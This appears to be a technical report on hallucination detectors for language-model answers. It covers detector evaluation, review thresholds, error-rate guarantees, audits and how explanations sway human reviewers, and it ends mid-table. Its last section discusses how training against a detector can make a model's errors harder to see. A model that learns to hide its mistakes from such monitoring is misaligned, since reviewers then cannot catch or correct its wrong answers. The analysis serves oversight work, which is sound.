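The researchers also tried the filter on 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The share of confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the filter also withheld 72% of answers to ordinary questions, so we would expect it to stop most made-up answers too. A fairer test would use a cut-off that accepts most answers to questions without a false premise.

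### A checklist for a new detector

#### Split the data by source

Answers that share a source belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Moran and Whiting did this by grouping answers by question. Ahtisham and colleagues' February 2026 paper describes a random split balanced only between right and wrong labels, which doesn't guarantee that answers from the same source stay together.

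The split between training and test data should match the kind of change the team expects. The team should hold out a whole subject if the detector will face new subjects, or every answer from one model if the model is likely to change.

#### Control for length

The detector should beat a token count on the same answers. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray interpretation, a classifier that used length, confidence, query type and one other feature had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for length alone.

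The method of marking answers right or wrong needs the same check. Many studies have used ROUGE, which scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual pass mark, whether or not they were correct. This makes any detector that favours short answers look better than it is. On one dataset, the perplexity of Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE marking, but 0.584 with a language model as the judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that length-based detectors did well against other detectors under word-overlap marking, but came last under language-model judges.

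#### Change the prompt

A small change in the prompt's wording can alter which confidence signal works best. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one signal's AUROC was 0.134 higher than another's when the prompt was a plain question, but 0.019 lower when the prompt included an instruction to give only the answer.

Stated confidence is especially sensitive to how the prompt asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence given as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lose points. Correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. For responses with a stated confidence of 90 or more, the model still passed 26.8% of the time when points were at stake.

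*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests robustness by keeping the response fixed and changing only the instructions around it. A hedge count would pass that test automatically because it depends only on the response. To test text signals, the team has to generate new explanations under each prompt, such as one asking for "a brief reason" and another asking for "the evidence", and then recompute the AUROC.

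#### Change the model version

Detectors that read a model's internal activations transfer badly to other models. *CHORD* (2026) trained three such detectors on each of three models of similar size, and they performed almost randomly on the other two. Detectors that read text are more likely to transfer, because different models write in the same language. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a text detector on mathematics solutions from GPT-4o-mini. It also worked well on solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

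A team should record the exact model version with every answer. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which build of Apple's model they tested, so nobody can tell whether a later update changed their results.

Retesting requires a fair number of new labels. Suppose the original test used 400 answers, 80 of them wrong, and the retest uses 200, 40 of them wrong. The margins of error for AUROC are about 0.06 and 0.10, so the margin for the difference is √(0.06² + 0.10²), or about 0.12. A fall smaller than that could easily be due to chance.

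#### Report the errors missed

An AUROC doesn't show which mistakes a detector misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted the wrong answers of two small models by rephrasing each question and asking it again. The table averages results from seven uncertainty-based detectors on prompts that invited the model to admit when it didn't know.

| Kind of wrong answer | Share of wrong answers | Missed by the detectors |
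|---|---|---|
| Some rewording produces the right answer | 64% | 35.9% |
| No rewording works, and the model expresses doubt at least once | 32% | 30.8% |
| No rewording works, and the model never expresses doubt | 4% | 50.4% |

Detectors based on the model's wording did worst on the last group, where the explanations express no doubt for them to detect. An overall miss rate would barely show this. Weighting the rows by their shares gives an overall rate of about 35%, and missing every mistake in the last group would have raised it only to about 37%.

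Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough to sort the mistakes reliably. A team could save effort by rewording only the questions behind the mistakes its detector missed. If many of those mistakes persist with no sign of doubt, a longer list of hedges won't help, and the team will need to check them against an outside source.

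## Setting the threshold and spending the review budget

Even a detector that works on new data only ranks answers by risk, so the team using it has to decide how risky an answer must be before someone checks it. That decision depends on how much a review costs, how much harm an error does and how often reviewers correct the errors they see.

### When a review is worth its cost

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that can refuse to classify an input. If refusing carries a fixed penalty, the system should refuse whenever the expected penalty for its best guess is higher. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, it should answer only when its best guess is at least 80% likely to be right.

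Sending an answer to review differs from refusing because the reviewer may miss the error. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* the cost of a review, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *r* the share of errors that reviewers fix. Accepting the answer costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, where the second term covers the errors that reviewers miss. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

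*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a review takes 2 minutes, an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to repair later, and reviewers fix 80% of errors. The threshold is 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5%, so the team should review any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If reviewers fixed only half the errors, the threshold would rise to 8%, because each review would save less repair time on average.

Reviewers also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If they spoil a share *s* of the right answers they see, the condition becomes

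*p* > (*c*/*L* + *s*) / (*r* + *s*).

If reviews spoil 2% of right answers, the threshold rises from 5% to 7.3%, and if they spoil 5%, it rises to 10.6%. At a spoiling rate of 5%, even free reviews would do more harm than good for answers with less than a 5.9% chance of being wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the same comparison for free reviews, with the system handing a case over when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. It also allows the expert's reliability to change over time, so a team should re-estimate *r* and *s* periodically.

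*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold an answer falls on. With a 5% threshold, the estimates have to be accurate near 5%, but they don't have to distinguish a 30% chance of being wrong from a 60% chance.

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewing hours or a target error rate instead of agreed costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy in all three situations is to rank the answers by expected loss and review those above a cut-off. A team that can review 100 answers a day should take the 100 riskiest. When too many answers tie at the cut-off, it can choose among them at random. If some errors are more serious than others, the ranking should use *p* × *L*, so an answer with a 10% chance of a 200-minute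 error comes before one with a 40% chance of a 20-minute error.

### Turning a score into a chance of error

A team that knows its costs still needs probabilities to set a threshold, and raw scores rarely provide them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open-weight models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97% but average error between 3% and 80%.

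The simplest remedy is to sort some labelled answers into groups by score and use each group's error rate. This takes a lot of labels near a low threshold. If 5 of 100 answers in a group are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Logistic regression makes better use of the same labels by fitting a smooth curve through all of them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*))),

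where *x* is the score and the program learns *a* and *b*. Take the two traces scored earlier by SELFDOUBT, the detector that combines a hedge ratio with stated confidence. They scored +2.0 and −1.5. If *a* were −1.5 and *b* were −0.8, their chances of error would be 4% and 43%. With a 5% threshold, the team would accept the first and review the second, and the cut-off on the raw score would be about 1.8.

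Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better trade-off between errors and refusals on remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors. A labelling project could set a separate threshold for each label if it has enough checked examples of each.

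### How the base rate changes the decision

Precision falls as wrong answers become rarer. If a detector flags a share *t* of wrong answers and *f* of right ones, and the base rate is *q*, then

precision = *tq* / [*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*)].

The table applies this to the detector introduced at the start, which flags 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. It also gives the total cost of three policies for 1,000 answers, using the costs above and assuming that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

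| Base rate | Precision | Errors among unflagged answers | Accept everything | Review flagged answers | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10.5% | 10,000 | 5,680 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 17% | 2.4% | 2,500 | 1,645 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 500 | 569 | 2,100 |

Precision is a poor guide to whether the detector is worth using. At a base rate of 20%, half the flagged answers are wrong, but 10.5% of the unflagged ones are wrong too. That is above the 5% threshold for review, so the team should review everything. At a base rate of 5%, five out of six flags are false alarms, yet the detector saves about a third of the cost. It saves money only at base rates between about 1.3% and 10%. If reviews were more expensive, both limits would be higher.

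A calibrated probability also goes out of date when the base rate changes. Suppose the team fitted its curve when 20% of answers were wrong, and a better model brings this down to 5%. If the detector still separates right from wrong answers equally well, every answer's odds of being wrong shrink by a factor of

(0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.21.

An answer to which the old curve assigns a 20% chance of being wrong now has a 5% chance. A team that kept using the old curve would needlessly review every answer that the curve places between 5% and 20%.

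The choice of calibration data can cause the same mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns against applying predictive values from patients selected for surgery to patients at their first assessment. Similarly, a curve fitted to answers that users complained about would overstate the risk of ordinary answers.

### The accuracy-coverage curve and SELFDOUBT's rule

An accuracy-coverage curve shows what share of answers a team would accept at each possible cut-off, and how accurate those answers would be. To draw it, a program uses the detector's scores to rank labelled answers from safest to riskiest, then plots the accuracy of the safest 10%, the safest 20% and so on. The curve ends at the model's overall accuracy, where the team accepts every answer. A detector that ranks at random produces a flat line.

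SELFDOUBT, by Pandey and colleagues, uses a two-stage rule to decide which answers to accept. It first accepts any answer whose trace contains no hedges. For the rest, it computes the full score, using averages and standard deviations from 90 unlabelled traces per model, and accepts the answer if the score is at least 0. It skips the first stage for any model with fewer than four hedge-free traces among the 90, which was the case only for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

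The first stage accepted 25.2% of answers, and 96.3% of those were right. Together, the two stages accepted 70.7% of answers with 89.7% accuracy, the result mentioned at the start. That accuracy is 9.2 points higher than accepting every answer would give. These figures also imply the accuracy of each group.

| Group | Share of all answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without hedges | 25.2% | 96.3% |
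| Accepted on the score | 45.5% | about 86% |
| Sent to review | 29.3% | about 58% |

The overall 89.7% combines two accepted groups that differ widely. About 14% of the answers accepted on the score were wrong, above the 5% threshold in the worked example. For 1,000 answers at those costs, the full rule would cost about 5,450, while accepting only the hedge-free answers and reviewing the rest would cost about 3,820. Reviewing everything would cost 3,950, so the detector saves little under these assumptions. The cut-off of 0 makes more sense if an error costs only about three to nine times as much as a review.

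Pandey and colleagues chose a threshold of 0 because it is the average score in the calibration traces, so it doesn't reflect how bad a missed mistake is compared with an unnecessary review. A team can raise the threshold to accept fewer answers with higher accuracy, but without labels it can't know how accurate those answers are on its own task. The 90 calibration traces also came from the same three multiple-choice benchmarks as the test questions. The researchers did not test prompts that discourage hedging, which could let many more wrong answers through the first stage.

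The second stage is harder because the first has already removed the easiest answers. On the remaining answers, SELFDOUBT's score had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for the hedge ratio alone.

### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

A cut-off that gives a 2% error rate on labelled data may have a higher error rate in use, even if nothing about the task changes. The rate on the labelled sample may have been low by chance, and a team that tries many cut-offs is likely to pick one whose rate was low partly for that reason. Several methods account for this.

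#### A bound that holds with high probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a labelled sample, a target error rate and an acceptable chance *δ* that the guarantee fails. Their program searches for the lowest cut-off that meets the target, halving the range each time. At each cut-off, it counts *k* errors among *n* accepted answers and finds the error rate *b* for which

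P(*k* or fewer errors among *n* answers) = *δ* / (number of cut-offs tried).

The true error rate is unlikely to be higher than *b*, because a higher rate would usually have produced more errors. Dividing *δ* by the number of cut-offs corrects for having tried several.

The search tries ten cut-offs on 1,000 labelled answers. If one of them accepts 300 answers and 6 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but with *δ* = 5% the program can guarantee only that the true rate is below about 5.1%. If the team had fixed that single cut-off in advance, the bound would be 3.9%.

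Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they set the target error rate at 1% and *δ* at 0.1%. The program accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. The classifier was already right about 93.5% of the time, so the target was much easier to reach than it would be for most of the language-model tasks described so far.

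#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler formula. For a loss between 0 and 1, the program picks the least strict cut-off for which

[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × (average loss on *n* labelled answers) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the target. The extra 1/(*n* + 1) treats the next answer as if it were the worst possible. The guarantee is also weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's. It holds on average over the calibration samples a team might draw, so a particular team can still end up with a cut-off that exceeds the target.

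The formula requires a loss that never increases as the cut-off becomes stricter, but the error rate among accepted answers can increase. If one of four accepted answers is wrong and a stricter cut-off removes a right one, the error rate rises from 25% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can increase in this way, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

A team can avoid the problem by limiting the share of *all* answers that are both accepted and wrong, because that share never rises as the cut-off gets stricter. With 1,000 labelled answers and a target of 5%, the formula allows up to 49 accepted errors. But if the team accepts only half its answers, 10% of the accepted ones could be wrong even when the target is met.

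*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to the error rate among accepted answers. Its guarantee includes a penalty that depends on how far the cut-off moves when one labelled example is removed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the estimated penalty was 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, so a team aiming for 10% errors would set the program's target at 9.4%. Angelopoulos estimates the penalty from resampled data and leaves to future work a proof that the estimate is reliable. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers an alternative whose guarantee holds for samples of any size.

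#### What the guarantees cannot do

None of these methods can make up for a weak detector or an inaccurate model. Kotte gives the smallest share of answers that any method must withhold to bring a base rate *q* down to a target *α*:

(*q* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% requires withholding at least 15.8% of answers, and more if any of the withheld answers are correct. The best of three bounds yielded an acceptable cut-off in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of 20% or lower. All 80 met their targets on the test data. Most of the combinations with no acceptable cut-off involved tasks where the base error rate was far above the target.

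The guarantees also assume that the labelled answers and the new ones are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source in no particular order). A new subject, prompt or model version breaks this assumption. When Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 runs exceeded the 10% target. These were severe tests, since the base rates on the new datasets were at least 40%, but the team could not have foreseen the failures from the original calibration data.

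A team can easily overlook that fifty labels from one transcript carry less information than fifty independent ones. Treating them as independent makes the bound on the error rate too low. Setting the cut-off on the answers used to train the detector has the same effect. Kotte's proof for combined scores requires separate data for learning the weights. A bound on the overall error rate also doesn't limit the error rate within a particular subject, where accepted answers may be wrong far more often.

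### Auditing the accepted answers

Reviewing only flagged answers makes the detector's recall look too high. In the original batch of 1,000, reviewers would find only the 120 errors that were flagged, so recall would appear to be 100% instead of 60%. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how it inflates a test's apparent sensitivity when only patients with positive results receive the definitive test.

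The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted answers as well. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 answers, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so finding no errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 from one subject gives a much looser bound of about 10% for that subject.

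The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 80%, an audit of 300 answers that finds no errors supports an upper bound of about 1.25%. Auditors should therefore work more carefully than ordinary reviewers, preferably by answering each question themselves before they see the model's answer.

An audit also lets the team estimate recall. If a check of 100 of the 760 accepted answers finds 10 errors, the team can estimate that about 76 errors got through and that the detector caught 120 of 196, or 61%. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 47% to 76%. Checking a larger random sample is a better solution than statistical correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* finds that such corrections work badly when the data contain few missed cases. In its example, only 97 of the 6,745 participants with negative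 tests, fewer than 2%, had been verified.

Audits have to continue after launch because the task may change. Kotte proves that if outcomes are known only for accepted answers, no method can guarantee a target error rate under arbitrary change while still accepting some answers. A team that reviews flagged answers and audits accepted ones can use the labels from both groups to refit the probability curve. It should weight each label by the number of answers it represents. If the team audits 100 of 760 accepted answers, each audited answer gets a weight of 7.6 and each reviewed answer gets a weight of 1. Without these weights, the new curve would overstate the risk of most answers.

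## What human reviewers gain and lose by reading explanations

Triage only works if reviewers correct most of the mistakes they receive. In the worked example for setting a threshold, reviewers fixed 80% of them. Reviewers will usually read the model's explanation, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could lower that share.

### Reviewers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

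Five groups of about 25 people each saw different material alongside the answers. The last column of the table gives each group's AUROC, calculated with the formula from the start of the report by treating the group as a yes/no detector.

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |
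| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
| Later explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading the model's reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people with traces did as well overall as people who read arguments for and against the answer. One-sided explanations written after the fact raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the two apart.

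Showing reviewers arguments for and against an answer lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The format also produces objections to right answers. In one published example, the model solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could have made, such as mishandling a substitution. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 study, found that a similar format lowered people's confidence in both their right and wrong judgments, compared with showing them retrieved passages.

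Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers whose explanation they found helpful and 36% of the rest. The published percentages imply that 55% of the answers with helpful explanations were right, compared with 44% of the others. As a yes/no flag for mistakes, a "not helpful" rating has an AUROC of about 0.56, far too low to justify such a large difference in acceptance.

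Reviewers this inaccurate can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose they replace every answer they reject, always correcting it if it was wrong and making it wrong if it was right. By the earlier formula, review by the group with full traces would then do more harm than good on any answer with less than a 35% chance of being wrong, even ignoring the time it takes.

### Reviewers who can check the answer

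Explanations seem to add little for people who can solve the problem themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates, all of whom had passed a placement test, judge answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgments of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justification helped.

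Palod and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. Those who said they knew the answer did better without an explanation (80.0%) than with a trace (63.6%), although these groups were small.

An explanation is more useful when it contains a specific mistake that a reader can find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's working and showed it to 50 people in six formats. Participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step working, but 57.1% of the time in the format they liked best, which sets out a plan before carrying it out.

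The preferred format also caused more false alarms on correct working, 19.2% compared with 7.7%. Those percentages probably represent five and two false alarms out of 26 judgments each, so this difference is less certain. Real mistakes are probably harder to find than the planted ones, which were wrong calculations or false premises in otherwise sound text. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats.

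### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues call an explanation's ability to help readers judge the answer "error verifiability". To measure it, they collect judgments of each answer with and without the explanation. They then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgment without the explanation was correct. The score is the average accuracy with the explanation over the four groups:

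*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

Suppose raters who see the explanation correctly judge 95% of the right answers they had judged correctly without it, and 80% of the right answers they had misjudged. For wrong answers, the figures are 70% and 30%. The score is the average of the four rates, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.30)/4, or 0.69.

Giving the groups equal weight stops an accurate model from earning a high score because its answers are usually right. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time, and so does a rater who ignores the explanation and repeats the earlier judgment. But a rater who solves each problem independently can score well without help from the explanation, so the measure is best suited to comparing different explanations of the same answers.

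#### Restyling compared with new information

The researchers used this measure to test ways of rewriting explanations from three small open models. They kept the answers unchanged and used three other language models as raters. The table shows the average change in the score, which started between 0.64 and 0.76. MMLU is a broad set of academic questions.

| Change to the explanation | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
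|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal wording | +0.017 | −0.026 | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| Numbered steps | +0.011 | −0.031 | +0.017 | +0.007 |
| Simpler wording | +0.002 | −0.066 | +0.015 | +0.006 |
| Comparison with other samples | +0.042 | +0.053 | +0.014 | −0.030 |
| Outside fact-check | not tested | not tested | +0.066 | +0.044 |

The first three changes give the rater no new evidence, and their effects were small or negative. Simplifying the text had the worst effect on GSM8K, perhaps because it removed steps that a rater could have checked.

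In the comparison with other samples, a model checks the original response against several others to the same question and rewrites the explanation to mention any disagreements. This helped on both mathematics sets, where an error in one calculation tends to conflict with the other samples. It did not help reliably on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each factual claim needs its own check. A model that has learned something false may also repeat it in every sample.

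The outside fact-check adds information that the samples lack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels each claim in the explanation as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten text marks the doubtful ones. The score rose for all three models on both factual sets. But a team that can run several samples or a stronger model could also feed the disagreement directly into its detector, so rewriting the explanation is worthwhile mainly because it shows a reviewer which claims to check.

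#### Wording matched to confidence

Zhu and colleagues also ranked responses by token probability, stated confidence or P(True), and rewrote the least confident *k*% of explanations to express doubt. In most cases the best value of *k* was 0% or 100%, and the gain was usually below 0.02. An intermediate value should have worked best if low confidence had picked out the mistakes. Hedging everything worked about as well as hedging selectively because the confidence scores did not identify the wrong answers well enough.

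All these tests of rewriting used language models as raters, which may benefit more from explanations than people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict how a model would answer a follow-up question. Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

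After reading explanations, 28 human participants improved their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants dropped a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. Hong and Roth describe the gains as consistent, which fits their model judges much better than their human participants.

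### The cues people rely on

#### Length and hedges

People tend to trust longer explanations more, although longer explanations are usually a sign of mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. In one experiment, the explanations were either long, short, or about nine words giving only the answer and the model's confidence.

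People were more confident when explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

Hedges had a strong effect too. People were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". People evidently understand these phrases, but *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, concludes that models systematically fail to convey uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

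People who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to those probabilities by keeping only the judgments in which it happened to match, such as those where a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". People told right answers from wrong ones better in this subset than with ordinary explanations. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different raters, models and questions. Steyvers and colleagues had also chosen questions that covered the whole range of confidence, which makes a confidence signal more useful.

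Even then, people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

#### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes/no factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its responses included an explanation and links to sources.

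| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

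Only 119 of the 308 participants opened any source. When the system was wrong, people who opened one reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may simply have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a team cannot assume about links that a model supplies.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people spot wrong answers. One response said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the questions themselves could account for some of the difference.

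The next table compares people's reactions with how well each cue predicts mistakes.

| Cue | How people react | How well it predicts mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer explanation | More confident in the answer | Longer traces are more often wrong (average AUROC of 0.69 in Braun and colleagues' tests) |
| Words of doubt | Less confident | Weak in short answers (about 0.57), better in full traces (0.77 for the hedge ratio) |
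| Contradiction | Somewhat less likely to agree | In 3 of 12 wrong and 0 of 12 right explanations, for an AUROC of 0.63 |
| Trace that seems unhelpful | Much less likely to accept | Weak (about 0.56) |
| Links to sources | More likely to agree with right answers, less likely with wrong ones | None from their presence alone, because the researchers decided which responses had them |

Length is the only cue in the table that people read in the wrong direction, so a program should measure it instead of leaving reviewers to judge it by eye. Reviewers should look for contradictions because they are rare in correct answers, but a reviewer who relies on them alone will miss most mistakes.

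### Designing the review screen

#### Before or after judging

As with audits, reviewers who can answer the question themselves should probably do so before they see the model's work. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) recommend asking for people's own reasoning first in *Explaining Too Much?*, but their experiment did not test that step on its own. They gave 559 people ten logic problems with an AI answer alone, with a summary of the model's reasoning, or with a full trace that appeared before the answer. The summaries raised trust but did not improve performance.

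People who saw full traces did worse than those who saw only the answer, even though they could form a view before they revealed it. The traces came from gpt-oss-20b and the other material from GPT-5, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model. People in all three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

Changing only the timing of an explanation may achieve little. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of presentation format in a fact-checking experiment where 68 participants saw the explanation immediately, after a delay or on request. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

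Making people think first also has limits. According to Zhu and colleagues' review of earlier research, such measures reduce over-reliance on AI without making people better at deciding when to rely on it. Reviewers who cannot answer the question themselves have no independent judgment to protect, so they need evidence more than a chance to think first.

#### Whether to show the detector's score

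None of these experiments showed reviewers a detector's score, but other studies have shown people similar numbers. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which showing people a system's confidence brought their trust closer to its accuracy but did not improve their decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) showed people uncertainty values for a model's responses. Some participants said they didn't understand where the values came from, and others noticed that the values did not always match the quality of the responses.

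The score is mainly used to select answers for review, so reviewers have little need to see it. A reviewer who sees a low score may check less carefully, and the confident errors that the detector missed have low scores. Hiding the score also lets a team mix audited answers with flagged ones so that reviewers treat both alike.

#### What to show instead

| Advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Link to sources that reviewers can open | Tested on 308 people and helped with both right and wrong answers |
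| Show where repeated samples disagree | Tested only with language models as raters; helped in mathematics |
| Mark claims that an outside check disputes | Tested only with language models as raters; helped on factual questions |
| Show arguments for and against | Tested on two groups of about 25 people; inconclusive |
| Use plain step-by-step working if reviewers need to find the faulty step | Tested on 50 people with planted errors |
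| Have reviewers judge before they read the explanation | Recommended, but not tested on its own in these experiments |
| Hide the detector's score | Not tested |

Sources are the best-supported choice, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests putting them before the explanation or leaving the explanation out at first. However, adding sources to answers without explanations raised the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when the system was wrong, and from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when it was right. The threshold calculation should include this extra review time.

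In the classroom study, the transcript around the teacher's remark and the definition of the talk move serve as the source. A reviewer could use these to choose a label, then see the model's label, and read the model's explanation only if the labels differ. Nobody has tested this design, but it would keep a fluent explanation from influencing the reviewer's first judgment.

A team can run its own test by adding answers with known labels to the review queue and randomly assigning reviewers to different screens. It should record the share of wrong answers reviewers catch and the share of right answers they wrongly reject or change. Reliably detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 60% requires nearly 400 wrong answers per screen. A smaller test could still reveal a screen that makes reviewers much less accurate.

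## What happens when models are trained against the detector

A detector's test results describe one version of a model, but the model will change, sometimes in response to the detector. Developers can apply direct pressure by subtracting the detector's score from the training reward, which lowers the reward for explanations that look suspicious. The pressure is indirect when training doesn't involve a detector but favours confident or short answers, which removes the hedges and extra length that a detector relies on. A team applies selection pressure when it tries several models or prompts and keeps the one that the detector flags least, even if it trains nothing.

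Any of these pressures can make a model more accurate, make its mistakes harder to see, or do both at once.

### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

If a share *q* of answers is wrong, and the detector flags a share *t* of the wrong answers and *f* of the right ones, the overall flag rate is

*F* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The detector from the start of the report flags 24% of answers (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15). Suppose it flags 17% of answers from a new version of the model. At least three changes could explain the fall.

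| | Before | Fewer errors | Hidden errors | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 4.4% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60% | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Right answers flagged | 15% | 15% | 15% | 6.25% |
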